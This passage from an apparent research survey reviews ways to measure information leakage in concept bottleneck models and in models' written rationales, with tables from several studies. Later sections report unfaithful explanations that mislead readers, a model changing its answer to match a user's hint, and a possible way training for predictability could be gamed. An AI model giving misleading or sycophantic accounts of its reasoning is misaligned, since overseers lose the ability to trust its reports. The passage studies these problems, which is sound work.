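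Since the scores can overlap in this way, Parisini and colleagues do not add them up. They conclude that one model leaks more than another if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is statistically compatible. If the scores point in opposite directions, the comparison is inconclusive.

Learned concept values are usually continuous, so an auditor has to estimate the entropies from a sample. Parisini and colleagues use a method based on the distances between neighbouring data points. Its bias depends on the number of dimensions, so it can't be used to compare a yes-or-no annotation with the vectors in a concept embedding model. For those models they report only how informative the vectors are, without subtracting a baseline, so a high figure may include legitimate information.

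### Correcting the concepts

An intervention tests both what the values contain and how the final predictor uses them. In the OR example, replacing each soft value for c1 with the true 0 or 1 cut accuracy from 100% to 75%, because the final predictor relied on the code.

Parisini and colleagues turn this into an intervention score:

S = A_ref − A_own

A_own is the accuracy of the model's own final predictor when it receives the true value of every concept. A_ref is the accuracy of a separate final predictor of the same design that was trained on true values. If that design is too simple for the task, both accuracies fall, and the subtraction removes the effect. In the OR example with both concepts listed, the score is 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25.

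Parisini and colleagues selected three pairs of models that had almost the same ordinary accuracy but differed in this score, including the pair described earlier that was trained on 3D shapes. TabularToy is a synthetic table of numbers with three concepts, and the other two datasets contain images of simple shapes. Each cell lists the first model's figure first.

| Dataset | Models | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
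|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5; logit, λ = 5 | 99.3%; 99.5% | 99.0%; 99.1% | 0.000; 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5; logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.3%; 99.2% | 96.5%; 96.5% | 0.000; 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1; soft, λ = 0.01 | 100%; 100% | 100%; 100% | 0.000; 0.674 |

In all three pairs, the two leakage scores correctly identified the model that lost accuracy. They also showed that leakage varied across concepts, which could help a user see which corrections are risky.

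Parisini and colleagues treat a poor result under intervention as proof of leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. They reason that if a predictor of the same design can do the task from the true concepts but this one can't, it must have learned to use something in the learned values that the true values lack. This assumes that the annotations are right and that the predictor can handle exact zeros and ones, although a predictor trained on values between 0.1 and 0.9 may never have received them.

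A good result proves much less, because the intervention score compares the corrected model only with the best predictor that uses the listed concepts. Suppose c2 is missing from the list in the OR example. The best predictor given only the true value of c1 is right 75% of the time, and so is the leaky model after correction. The intervention score is therefore 0, even though c1 still has a leakage score of 0.62. The raw fall in accuracy from 100% to 75% would reveal the problem.

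Correcting the concepts in a concept embedding model may not reduce its accuracy even when they leak the label, because the vector that a correction selects can also contain the label. Parisini and colleagues found that some of these models had severe leakage and an intervention score near zero.

### How closely the scores track the damage

Parisini and colleagues also trained at least 60 models on each of eight datasets, using soft or logit concepts and different values of λ. They then correlated each leakage measure with the intervention score. They included the older Oracle Impurity Score (2023), which measures how well each learned concept predicts the other concepts. "Low" and "high" in the table describe how strongly the true concepts depend on one another.

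| Dataset | Concepts-task score | Interconcept score | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, low | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, high | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, low | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, high | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, low | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, high | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

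The concepts-task score had a higher correlation than the older Oracle Impurity Score on all eight datasets, and its correlation was statistically significant on all of them, compared with three for the older score. The evidence for the interconcept score is weaker, because it did slightly worse than the older score on three datasets.

Even the best of these scores is a rough guide to individual models. A correlation of 0.49 on skin lesions means that the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the damage. Some of that correlation may come from differences in λ between the models, since weak concept supervision increases both leakage and the loss under intervention. Differences in λ can't explain the gap between the two TabularToy models above, because both used λ = 5.

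A perfect correlation would not be desirable, since interventions miss some leaks. Information can be present in the concept layer without affecting the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a synthetic benchmark in which models classify cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. The list of concepts covered six kinds of foot, but 40% of the test robots had other kinds. For these robots, a probe trained on a concept embedding model's vectors could tell whether the feet were pointed or flat with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on the familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The vectors contained the foot shape, but a predictor trained on familiar robots could not reliably decode it, and the model's own final predictor made little use of it.

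### Other baselines and their blind spots

The simplest alternative, used by Kalampalikis and colleagues, is to compare a model's accuracy with the highest accuracy the true concepts allow. A model that exceeds this ceiling leaks. When Parisini and colleagues deleted two of the six concepts from 3dshapes, the ceiling fell from 100% to 65.5%, yet models with weak concept supervision stayed about as accurate as before. But if the true concepts fully determine the label, the ceiling is 100% and no model can exceed it, however much it leaks.

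Another approach is to predict the label from concepts that should be nearly useless for it. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers on the weakest concept alone, one using its true values and the other its learned values, and record how much better the learned values predict the label. They repeat this with the two weakest concepts, then three, and so on until they have used every concept. The score is the average of the positive gaps, scaled so that its maximum is 1.

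The task on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. A model trained on human annotations scored 0.41, and one trained on a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers scored 0.99. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a code that a linear classifier can't decode.

Their bird results suggest that the leakage score can also miss leakage. One model that learned its concepts from an image-and-text model scored 0.25 for concept quality, compared with 0.91 for a model trained on expert annotations. It predicted species almost as well (0.68 against 0.69), so it probably got much of its information about species from something other than the named concepts. Its leakage score was still only 0.01. The true bird concepts predict species so well that the learned values could hardly do better.

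The concepts-task score has a related weakness, because it compares amounts of information without checking that the information is the same. If a model outputs the true value of c2 under the name "c1", that value provides 0.311 bits about the label, as much as c1 would, so the score is 0. Concept accuracy would expose such a complete swap, since the value would match c1 only half the time, but a partial swap would be harder to notice.

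Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by asking what the learned values add for someone who already knows the true ones:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and learned concepts together, then comparing their average logarithmic losses. In effect, this measures usable information, with the type of classifier as the family V. The estimates depend heavily on that type. In tests on synthetic data with 30 levels of leakage in each configuration, estimates from XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, followed the true level most consistently. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although the quantity itself cannot be negative. In a preliminary test on trained models, also with synthetic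 data, the estimate fell as λ rose.

This measure has the same limitation as the accuracy ceiling. If the true concepts determine the label, H(y | c) is zero, so the learned values can't add any information about the label.

The Oracle Impurity Score measures how much the learned value of each concept reveals about the other concepts. For every ordered pair of concepts, a small neural network tries to predict the true value of one from the learned value of the other. The score grows with the difference between these predictions and predictions from true values. With 112 bird concepts, this requires 12,432 networks. Parisini and colleagues found that the results varied widely between repeated evaluations of the same model, and that hard-concept models, which should score zero, scored about as high as models with substantial leakage. The score also doesn't capture information about the label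 that is unrelated to the other listed concepts.

In the OR example, the results of these measures depend heavily on the list of concepts. The encoder and final predictor are the same in both columns. The impurity figure assumes ideal networks, which could predict c2 with an AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy) of 0.875 from the soft value of c1, compared with 0.5 from the true value of c1.

| Measure | Both concepts listed | Only c1 listed |
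|---|---|---|
| Concepts-task score for c1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Intervention score | 0.25 | 0 |
| Accuracy above the ceiling | 0 points | 25 points |
| Label information added to the true concepts | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Oracle Impurity Score | 0.38 | Undefined |

An auditor who uses only one of the middle three measures will find no leakage in one of the two columns. The intervention score complements the ceiling. It detects a model that relies on a code when it could have used the listed concepts, while the ceiling detects a model that makes up for missing concepts.

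### A low score because the label bypasses the concepts

All of these scores except the accuracy ceiling and the intervention score evaluate the concept values, so they can be misleading if the label doesn't depend on those values. Skirzyński and colleagues found a clear case when they trained four kinds of model on the robot task and calculated the scores of Parisini and colleagues for each. One was an energy-based model, which learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together, and another was a probabilistic model, which represents each concept as a distribution over vectors.

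| Model | Concepts-task score | Interconcept score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Until a user corrects a concept, the energy-based model predicts the label from the image, so its concept values don't need to contain surplus information and have almost none. This gives the model the lowest leakage score, but its concept values explain the decision less well than leaky values, which do influence the label. The scores come from a single training run, but the low score results from the model's design, not chance.

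Correcting the energy-based model's concepts exposes the bypass, because after a correction the model switches to predicting the label from its concepts. In one version of the task, CLIP, an image-and-text model, supplied the concept labels for training. The energy-based model's accuracy in that version fell from 83.8% to 66.2% after users corrected at most one concept per robot, even though the corrections were right.

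Skirzyński and colleagues also tried "correcting" each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. If the model predicts that a robot probably has pointed feet, the intervention sets that value to yes. This separates the effect of replacing the model's internal value from the effect of adding new information. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received an intervention.

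| Model | True concept labels in training: own answers | True concept labels in training: true answers | CLIP labels in training: own answers | CLIP labels in training: true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0 | +27.7 | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Concept embedding | −18.0 | +9.3 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Probabilistic | −17.7 | −6.7 | −13.8 | −9.7 |
| Energy-based | −6.0 | +3.5 | −44.5 | −43.2 |

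When the training uses true concept labels, the standard model passes only yes-or-no values to its final predictor, so replacing them with the model's own answers changes nothing. When the training uses CLIP's labels, the standard model is a version that passes continuous scores, and replacing those with the model's own answers does almost as much harm as replacing them with the true answers. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models depend on leaked information, which any intervention destroys.

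That conclusion may be too strong, since rounding a value of 0.55 to "yes" also discards legitimate uncertainty about the concept. Still, an auditor can apply the test to models whose concepts nobody has labelled by hand, whereas the leakage scores require concept annotations.

The same pattern appeared in photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered the accuracy of a model that learned its concepts through CLIP from 84.8% to 44.5%. Those figures come from one run. Over several runs on images of skin lesions, corrections again helped only the model trained on human annotations.

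A leakage score is therefore informative only if the auditor calculates it on everything the final predictor receives. Parisini and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in concept embedding models. As they strengthened concept supervision, leakage disappeared from the concept probabilities a user would look at, but the vectors that determine the label contained more and more information about other concepts.

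### The case for benign leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will require. A model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and people generally won't accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability. Such a model needs some way to use information in the input that its concepts miss, and the important question is whether users can still correct those concepts.

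Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They assume that the representation of each concept i, written Ĉᵢ, has a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves alone. R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i:

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

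Sufficiency means that the remainder contains everything in the input X that helps predict the label Y and is missing from the concepts C. Localization means that what a concept contributes to the label is in the part a user can change. In the OR example, the soft value for c1 fails localization if c2 is missing from the list, because a single number carries both c1 and the hint about c2, so correcting c1 erases the hint.

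To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = average of L_y( f(g(x | C := c)), y )

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after an intervention has set every concept to its true value. The final predictor f must then predict the label from this corrected output. If f is flexible enough and the interventions change only the concept parts, the lowest possible value of this term is:

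H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), so minimising the loss maximises the information the remainder adds. The objective is designed to reward the model for carrying information the concepts leave out, as long as it remains after a correction.

This term does not directly enforce localization. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization emerges because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a true concept value supplied during training is simpler than learning to encode the same concept again elsewhere. To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with L_int and no concept loss, treating 22 of its neurons as if they were concepts. The neurons came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 81% (guessing gives 50%). This is suggestive, although models with ordinary concept training reach about 94%.

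The main experiment uses bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model is a hybrid that passes 22 concept values and 500 unnamed values to its final predictor. With L_int, the hybrid identified 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model that used only the concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and corrections improved both. Without L_int, corrections did not improve the hybrid.

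The independent model gets some of its 22 concepts wrong, so the missing concepts don't account for all of the 26-point difference. But the hybrid was more accurate after several corrections than the independent model was with all 22 concepts corrected, so the hybrid must have used information from outside the list.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct, but they also show that L_int can't make every design safe. On animal photographs, with only 9 of 85 concepts, soft models trained with L_int were more accurate than independent ones at first, then lost accuracy as users corrected them. These models represent each concept with a single number, so correcting a concept overwrites the leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may make interventions much less effective when new data differ from the training data, and sets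 aside the risk that a model will rely on spurious patterns, arguing that all neural networks share it.

### Can a user still reconstruct the decision?

Another objection to leaky models is that people can't work out from the concept values how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of every model with an incomplete concept list, leaky or not. The reply doesn't distinguish between explaining why a bird belongs to its species and explaining why a model made its prediction. With an incomplete list, no model can fully explain the bird's species. But if a model doesn't leak, its 22 concept values and the final predictor's weights fully explain its prediction, even a wrong one, because anyone who has them can recalculate it. Recalculating the hybrid's prediction also requires the 500 unnamed values, which have no stated meaning.

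Espinosa Zarlenga also compares the weights directly. For each species, the five largest weights in the hybrid shared an average of 4.3 inputs with the five largest in the independent model. Two independent models that started from different random seeds shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.0 with the independent model. This is good evidence that the hybrid uses its named concepts in much the same way as a model without leakage. It is weak evidence of how much the unnamed values contribute, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and a small weight has a large effect if the value it multiplies is large.

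A more direct check would be to hold the unnamed values at their averages and count how many predictions change. The concepts are a nearly complete explanation if few predictions change, and a partial one if many do. Espinosa Zarlenga reasonably argues that a partial explanation is still useful, provided users know it is partial.

When no further concepts are available, Parisini and colleagues would usually conclude that the task is unsuitable for a concept-based model, while Espinosa Zarlenga would train one with benign leakage. In the cancer treatment example, a hybrid could use its unnamed values to store information about whether the cancer has spread. A doctor could then correct the tumour grade without disturbing that information, and the recommendation would probably improve. But two patients with identical values for every listed concept could receive different recommendations, and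 the doctor couldn't tell why from the explanation.

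## Measuring what a written rationale adds beyond the answer

Annotators can supply the true value of each concept in a concept layer, but a paragraph of reasoning, usually called a rationale, has no such standard to be compared against. Researchers therefore measure how much a rationale helps a reader. The reader is normally a second language model, called the simulator, which predicts the answer once from the question alone and once from the question and the rationale. The rationale's score is the improvement in the simulator's accuracy.

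"The answer is True" gets the best possible score on this measure, because a simulator that copies the answer makes no mistakes. Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA, the dataset with the question about Chuck Norris and the horse. The annotators' facts raised accuracy by 13.8 percentage points, and the bare answer raised it by 40.6. Switching from accuracy to usable information beyond the question doesn't help. The facts scored 0.121 and the bare answer 0.673, close to the maximum of 0.693 for a true-or-false question with even odds. (These figures use natural logarithms, so 0.693 equals 1 bit.)

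### Averaging leaking and non-leaking rationales separately

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to stop leaking rationales from dominating the average. Their simulator predicts the answer that the explaining model gave, right or wrong. It also predicts this answer from the rationale without the question, and a rationale counts as leaking if that prediction matches the model's answer.

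Each rationale has a gain of 1 if it corrects the simulator's prediction, −1 if it spoils a correct one, and 0 if it makes no difference. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ (average gain of leaking rationales + average gain of non-leaking rationales)

Suppose that 90 of 100 rationales only state the answer and the other 10 give partial evidence without leaking it. The simulator is right 60% of the time without a rationale, 100% of the time with a stated answer and 70% of the time with partial evidence. The average gain is 37 points, and LAS is 25. LAS gives the 90 leaking rationales less weight but still counts their full 40-point gain. If all 100 leak, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

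This situation is realistic, because most human explanations leak by this definition. Hase and colleagues report that about 85% leak in CoS-E, a set of explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions. In e-SNLI, a set of explanations for why one sentence does or doesn't imply or contradict another, about 97% leak, so the remaining 3% determine half the score. Hase and colleagues do not consider leaking a fault in itself.

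The adjustment changes some conclusions. On the commonsense questions, the simulator's accuracy was 92.3% with one model's explanations and 90.1% with human explanations. However, the model's explanations had a LAS score of −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human ones. LAS still does not penalise a rationale for being derived from the answer. On both datasets, models that explained a given answer scored higher than similar models that wrote their explanations from the question alone.

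Hase and colleagues also collected crowdworker ratings, which had little relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone. People may reasonably prefer explanations that lead to the answer, or they may give higher ratings simply because the answer is present, which also helps the simulator.

### Subtracting an empty rationale

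Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale with an empty one that already contains the answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For a rationale r, an answer y and an empty rationale b, the score is:

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Chen and colleagues train one evaluator, g, to predict the answer from the rationale and the empty text together, and another, g′, to predict it from the empty text alone. If g′ gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and g gives it 0.8, the score is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. A restatement should score about zero, and a rationale that points to a different answer should score below zero.

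On ECQA, a more careful set of human explanations for commonsense questions, REV scored empty rationales low, while LAS and the plain accuracy gain scored them high. Crowdworkers also judged how much new information rationales from four sources added for 230 of these questions. REV's ranking of the sources matched theirs, while the other two measures swapped the last two.

Reasoning can get a high REV score even when the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues scored reasoning from two older language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, on commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its reasoning had an average REV score of 0.92. LaMDA answered only 59% correctly, but its average score was 0.99. LaMDA's reasoning supported its wrong answers about as well as its right ones.

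The method also needs an empty rationale that leaves the evaluator partly uncertain of the answer. In the mushroom example, the evaluator still has to work out which words in the sentence were the answer. On a true-or-false question, whether the sentence is affirmative or negative reveals the answer, so a real rationale can add almost nothing. The e-SNLI data has a similar problem. In one of its empty rationales, a dog running in the surf "indicates" a dog at the beach, and the verb reveals the label. Human explanations scored only 0.075 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.794 on ECQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to formulaic explanations, but a baseline that reveals the label would lower the score too.

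Jiang and colleagues also criticize REV because its evaluators never receive the original question. A rationale that merely repeats the question can therefore score 0.436, even though a human reader would already have the question and learn nothing from the rationale.

### Training an evaluator to ignore leaking words

RORA, the method of Jiang and colleagues, goes back to using the question X as the baseline and tries to discount the leaking part of the rationale, R_L:

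RORA = Hᵥ(Y | X) − Hᵥ(Y | X, R without R_L)

Wording that leaks the answer usually can't be cut cleanly out of a sentence, so the approach is to train an evaluator to disregard it. The first step uses a small, crude text classifier to predict the answer from the rationale alone. This classifier can't follow an argument, so it has to rely on words that give the answer away. An attribution method estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's predictions across the dataset, and words above a threshold count as leaking.

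A language model then rewrites these words once for each possible answer. For example, "The answer is True" becomes one copy with True and another with False, and both copies keep the correct label. The model usually leaves words that aren't strongly connected to the label unchanged, so the annotators' facts should remain.

The evaluator learns from all the copies together. Since every rationale now appears with both endings, the stated answer no longer predicts the label. A penalty in the training loss pushes the evaluator further towards features that work equally well in every version:

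Loss = Σₑ [ Lᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Lᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Lᵉ is the prediction loss on the copies written for answer e, Φ is the evaluator, and w rescales its output. The penalty is zero when no small rescaling would improve the evaluator on the copies for any answer. The final score is the average log-probability that this evaluator assigns to the correct answer when given the original rationales, minus the same average for a model that receives only the question.

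Blanking out the leaking words would be simpler, but Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models can learn from the gaps. For example, a blank before an English verb often replaces a negation. An evaluator trained on both blanked and original texts could also learn to copy the answer when it is present and use the facts otherwise.

### Four rationales for the same answer

Jiang and colleagues applied the measures to four kinds of rationale for StrategyQA questions. The last two columns are planted cases, which are explanations deliberately written as restatements. RORA normally uses T5, a small language model, as its evaluator. The bottom row gives results with DeBERTa, a stronger model, instead.

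| Measure | Annotators' facts | Facts plus "The answer is True" | Question and answer reworded | "The answer is True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with DeBERTa | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

Adding the answer to the facts barely changes the RORA score, and both versions score well above the restatements. REV wrongly scores the facts lowest of the four and the bare answer highest, probably because the empty baseline had already revealed most of the answer and the word "True" removed the remaining doubt.

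RORA still gives restatements some credit. With T5 as the evaluator, each restatement gets at least a third of the credit that the real facts get. With DeBERTa, that share falls below 7%, and the score for the facts more than triples. A RORA score therefore means little by itself, and an auditor should compare it with the same evaluator's scores on planted cases. The scores also depend on RORA's settings. Lowering the threshold for leaking words from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the reworded statements' score to about zero. Raising λ above 100 pushed every score towards zero, including the real facts' scores.

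REV does better when each question has its own list of possible answers. On ECQA, human explanations scored 0.284 under REV, reworded answers 0.013 and bare answers −0.010. Under RORA, the scores were 1.30, 0.325 and 0.025, so reworded answers scored a quarter as high as human explanations. A crude classifier can spot the word "True" across a whole dataset more easily than it can spot a paraphrase of an answer that appears only once.

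### What the human ratings support

Annotators rated rationales from four language models for 229 StrategyQA questions, on a scale from −1 (does not support the answer) to 3 (gives enough new information). Nobody rated the four rationales in the table above.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| RORA | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
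| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |
| Accuracy gain | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |

RORA ranks the models in the same order as people did, but so does the plain accuracy gain, which gives the maximum score to a rationale that only states the answer. Agreement with people on these rationales is therefore not evidence that a measure resists leakage. Across individual rationales, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV, so even RORA accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings.

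These rationales come from models released in 2022 and 2023, which are far weaker than current ones. A current model can restate an answer in more varied language, and RORA's small classifier might not detect the restatement. Neither REV nor RORA checks whether the facts in a rationale are true.

In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) used newer but still small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a simpler safeguard. Each model received a question with its correct answer and instructions to write an explanation without stating that answer. A program then replaced any remaining label words with "XXX". Three models read the explanations and answered the questions. The figures are the average accuracy of these three models.

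| Explanation | StrategyQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 50% |
| Human | 64% | 61% |
| Written by a small DeepSeek model | 85% | 95% |

Zaninello and colleagues conclude that good explanations supply relevant knowledge that the question leaves implicit. Leakage could also produce their results, because the DeepSeek model had the correct answer when it wrote the explanation, and the program masked only explicit references to the label. A masked restatement of the answer would be a useful baseline, since it would show how much of the answer remains after masking.

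### Asking about a changed question

In the measures described so far, a reader predicts an answer that the rationale may contain. Counterfactual simulatability instead measures how well the reader can predict the model's answer to a changed question. Suppose a model's rationale is that Chuck Norris could ride a horse because horses are bigger than people. A reader can infer from this that the model would probably answer no if asked whether he could ride a hamster, but can't infer that from "The answer is True."

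For this to work as a test for restatement, the reader must know the model's original answer even when it does not receive the explanation. A restatement then tells the reader nothing new, so its expected benefit is zero. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build this into a measure called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

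A_with and A_without are the reader's accuracy on changed questions with and without the explanation. The result is the share of the reader's errors that explanations remove. One check shows why the baseline needs the original answer. Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, gave almost the same answer to every question in a dataset. The model had the largest gain in the Qwen 3 family when the baseline left out its original answer, mostly because a reader learns a lot from a single answer by such a model. Its gain was the smallest in the family when the baseline included that answer.

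Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, all released in 2025, on yes-or-no tasks from seven datasets. The tasks included diagnosing heart disease, predicting whether an employee would leave and choosing whom a car should hit. They used 1,000 pairs of original and changed questions from each dataset. Except in the car dilemmas, the changed question used another record from the dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Using existing records avoids the medically impossible patients that automatic editing can produce.

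Five models acted as readers: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the readers' average accuracy for some of the models tested. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five readers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five wrong |
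|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, with average NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. NSG varied widely between tasks, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations by Gemma 3 12B made the readers' predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4%.

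Mayne and colleagues called the cases in the last column "egregious unfaithfulness" in a summary on the forum LessWrong, then renamed them "highly misleading unfaithfulness" in the conference version of the paper. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

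That explanation clearly misled its readers, but the measure also counts cases where readers would have been wrong without the explanation. Even an empty explanation can be counted if the answer to the changed question is hard to predict. The rate doesn't distinguish misleading explanations from useless ones, so it is only an upper limit on how often explanations mislead all five readers.

### How much of the gain comes from the model's own reasons

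Any sensible text about heart disease might help a reader predict a diagnosis, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the three strongest GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. For the three strongest Gemma 3 models, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. In all five families, NSG was higher with the models' own explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 points.

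This is good evidence that the explanations contain information specific to each model. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The changed question gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company, and the models gave different answers. All five readers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

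But around nine-tenths of the average gain remained with borrowed explanations. Models may share many criteria, so a borrowed explanation could be accurate by coincidence. It may also just remind the reader of general medical or economic knowledge. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) raise the related concern that human readers may predict a model's behaviour from their knowledge of the world instead of from the explanation.

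The readers' own habits also affect the result. When the model had kept its answer, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without an explanation and 18.2% with one. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, observed the opposite habit in their readers, who tended to repeat the model's original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when that answer was wrong. They found that explanations help both people and language models, but the benefit depends on the reader and on how the researcher changes the question.

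An emphatic repetition of the answer could also make a reader less inclined to expect a change, so a restatement might have a gain above zero in practice, even though it contains no reasons. Planted restatements would show how large this effect is.

Stronger readers benefit less from the explanations. The explanations removed about a third of the errors made by the three readers that were weakest without help, but less than a quarter of those made by GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. NSG figures are therefore comparable only when they come from the same readers and questions.

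A low score does not prove that an explanation is empty either. If a diagnosis depended on chest pain and the changed record differs only in cholesterol, an accurate explanation that mentions only chest pain may not help predict the new diagnosis. Some errors are also unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that inconsistency alone would limit Qwen3-32B to an NSG of 77.8%. It scored 35.6%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall.

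### Training models to be predictable

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the same idea as a training target. They reward a model for reasoning that lets a simulator predict the model's answers to changed questions, and compare this simulator with one that receives only the original answer.

In one set of experiments, a language model altered each question, for instance by replacing "most" with "least". Hase and Potts kept only alterations where the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator could not rely on its own opinion. Before training, the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b improved prediction by 1.5 points on sentence-pair questions and on questions about justice. Training raised this to 2.4 and 3 points, respectively. On everyday ethics and law, predictions improved because the model's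 answers became more consistent, not because its reasoning became more informative.

Training had a much larger effect when the changed question differed only by a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. On the sentence-pair questions, the share of cue-driven answers that a simulator could identify from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In a question about whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, the user hinted that it was not. The trained model gave reasons for "yes", then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and answered "no".

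That admission is what an overseer would want to know. It also helps the simulator by stating what the model would have said without the hint. A model trained this way could learn to list its answers to likely variants of a question without giving reasons for any of them. The list would be highly predictive, but the leakage problem would return, because the text would now leak the answer to the changed question instead of the original one. The results don't show that this happened, but the reward doesn't rule it out.

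### A text that informs the reader but not the model

LAS, REV, RORA and NSG all measure what a reader gains from a text. Mayne and colleagues state this restriction in their LessWrong summary, saying that they study whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning, regardless of whether it helped produce the answer. They justify this choice by arguing that more capable models will do more of their reasoning internally, before writing anything.

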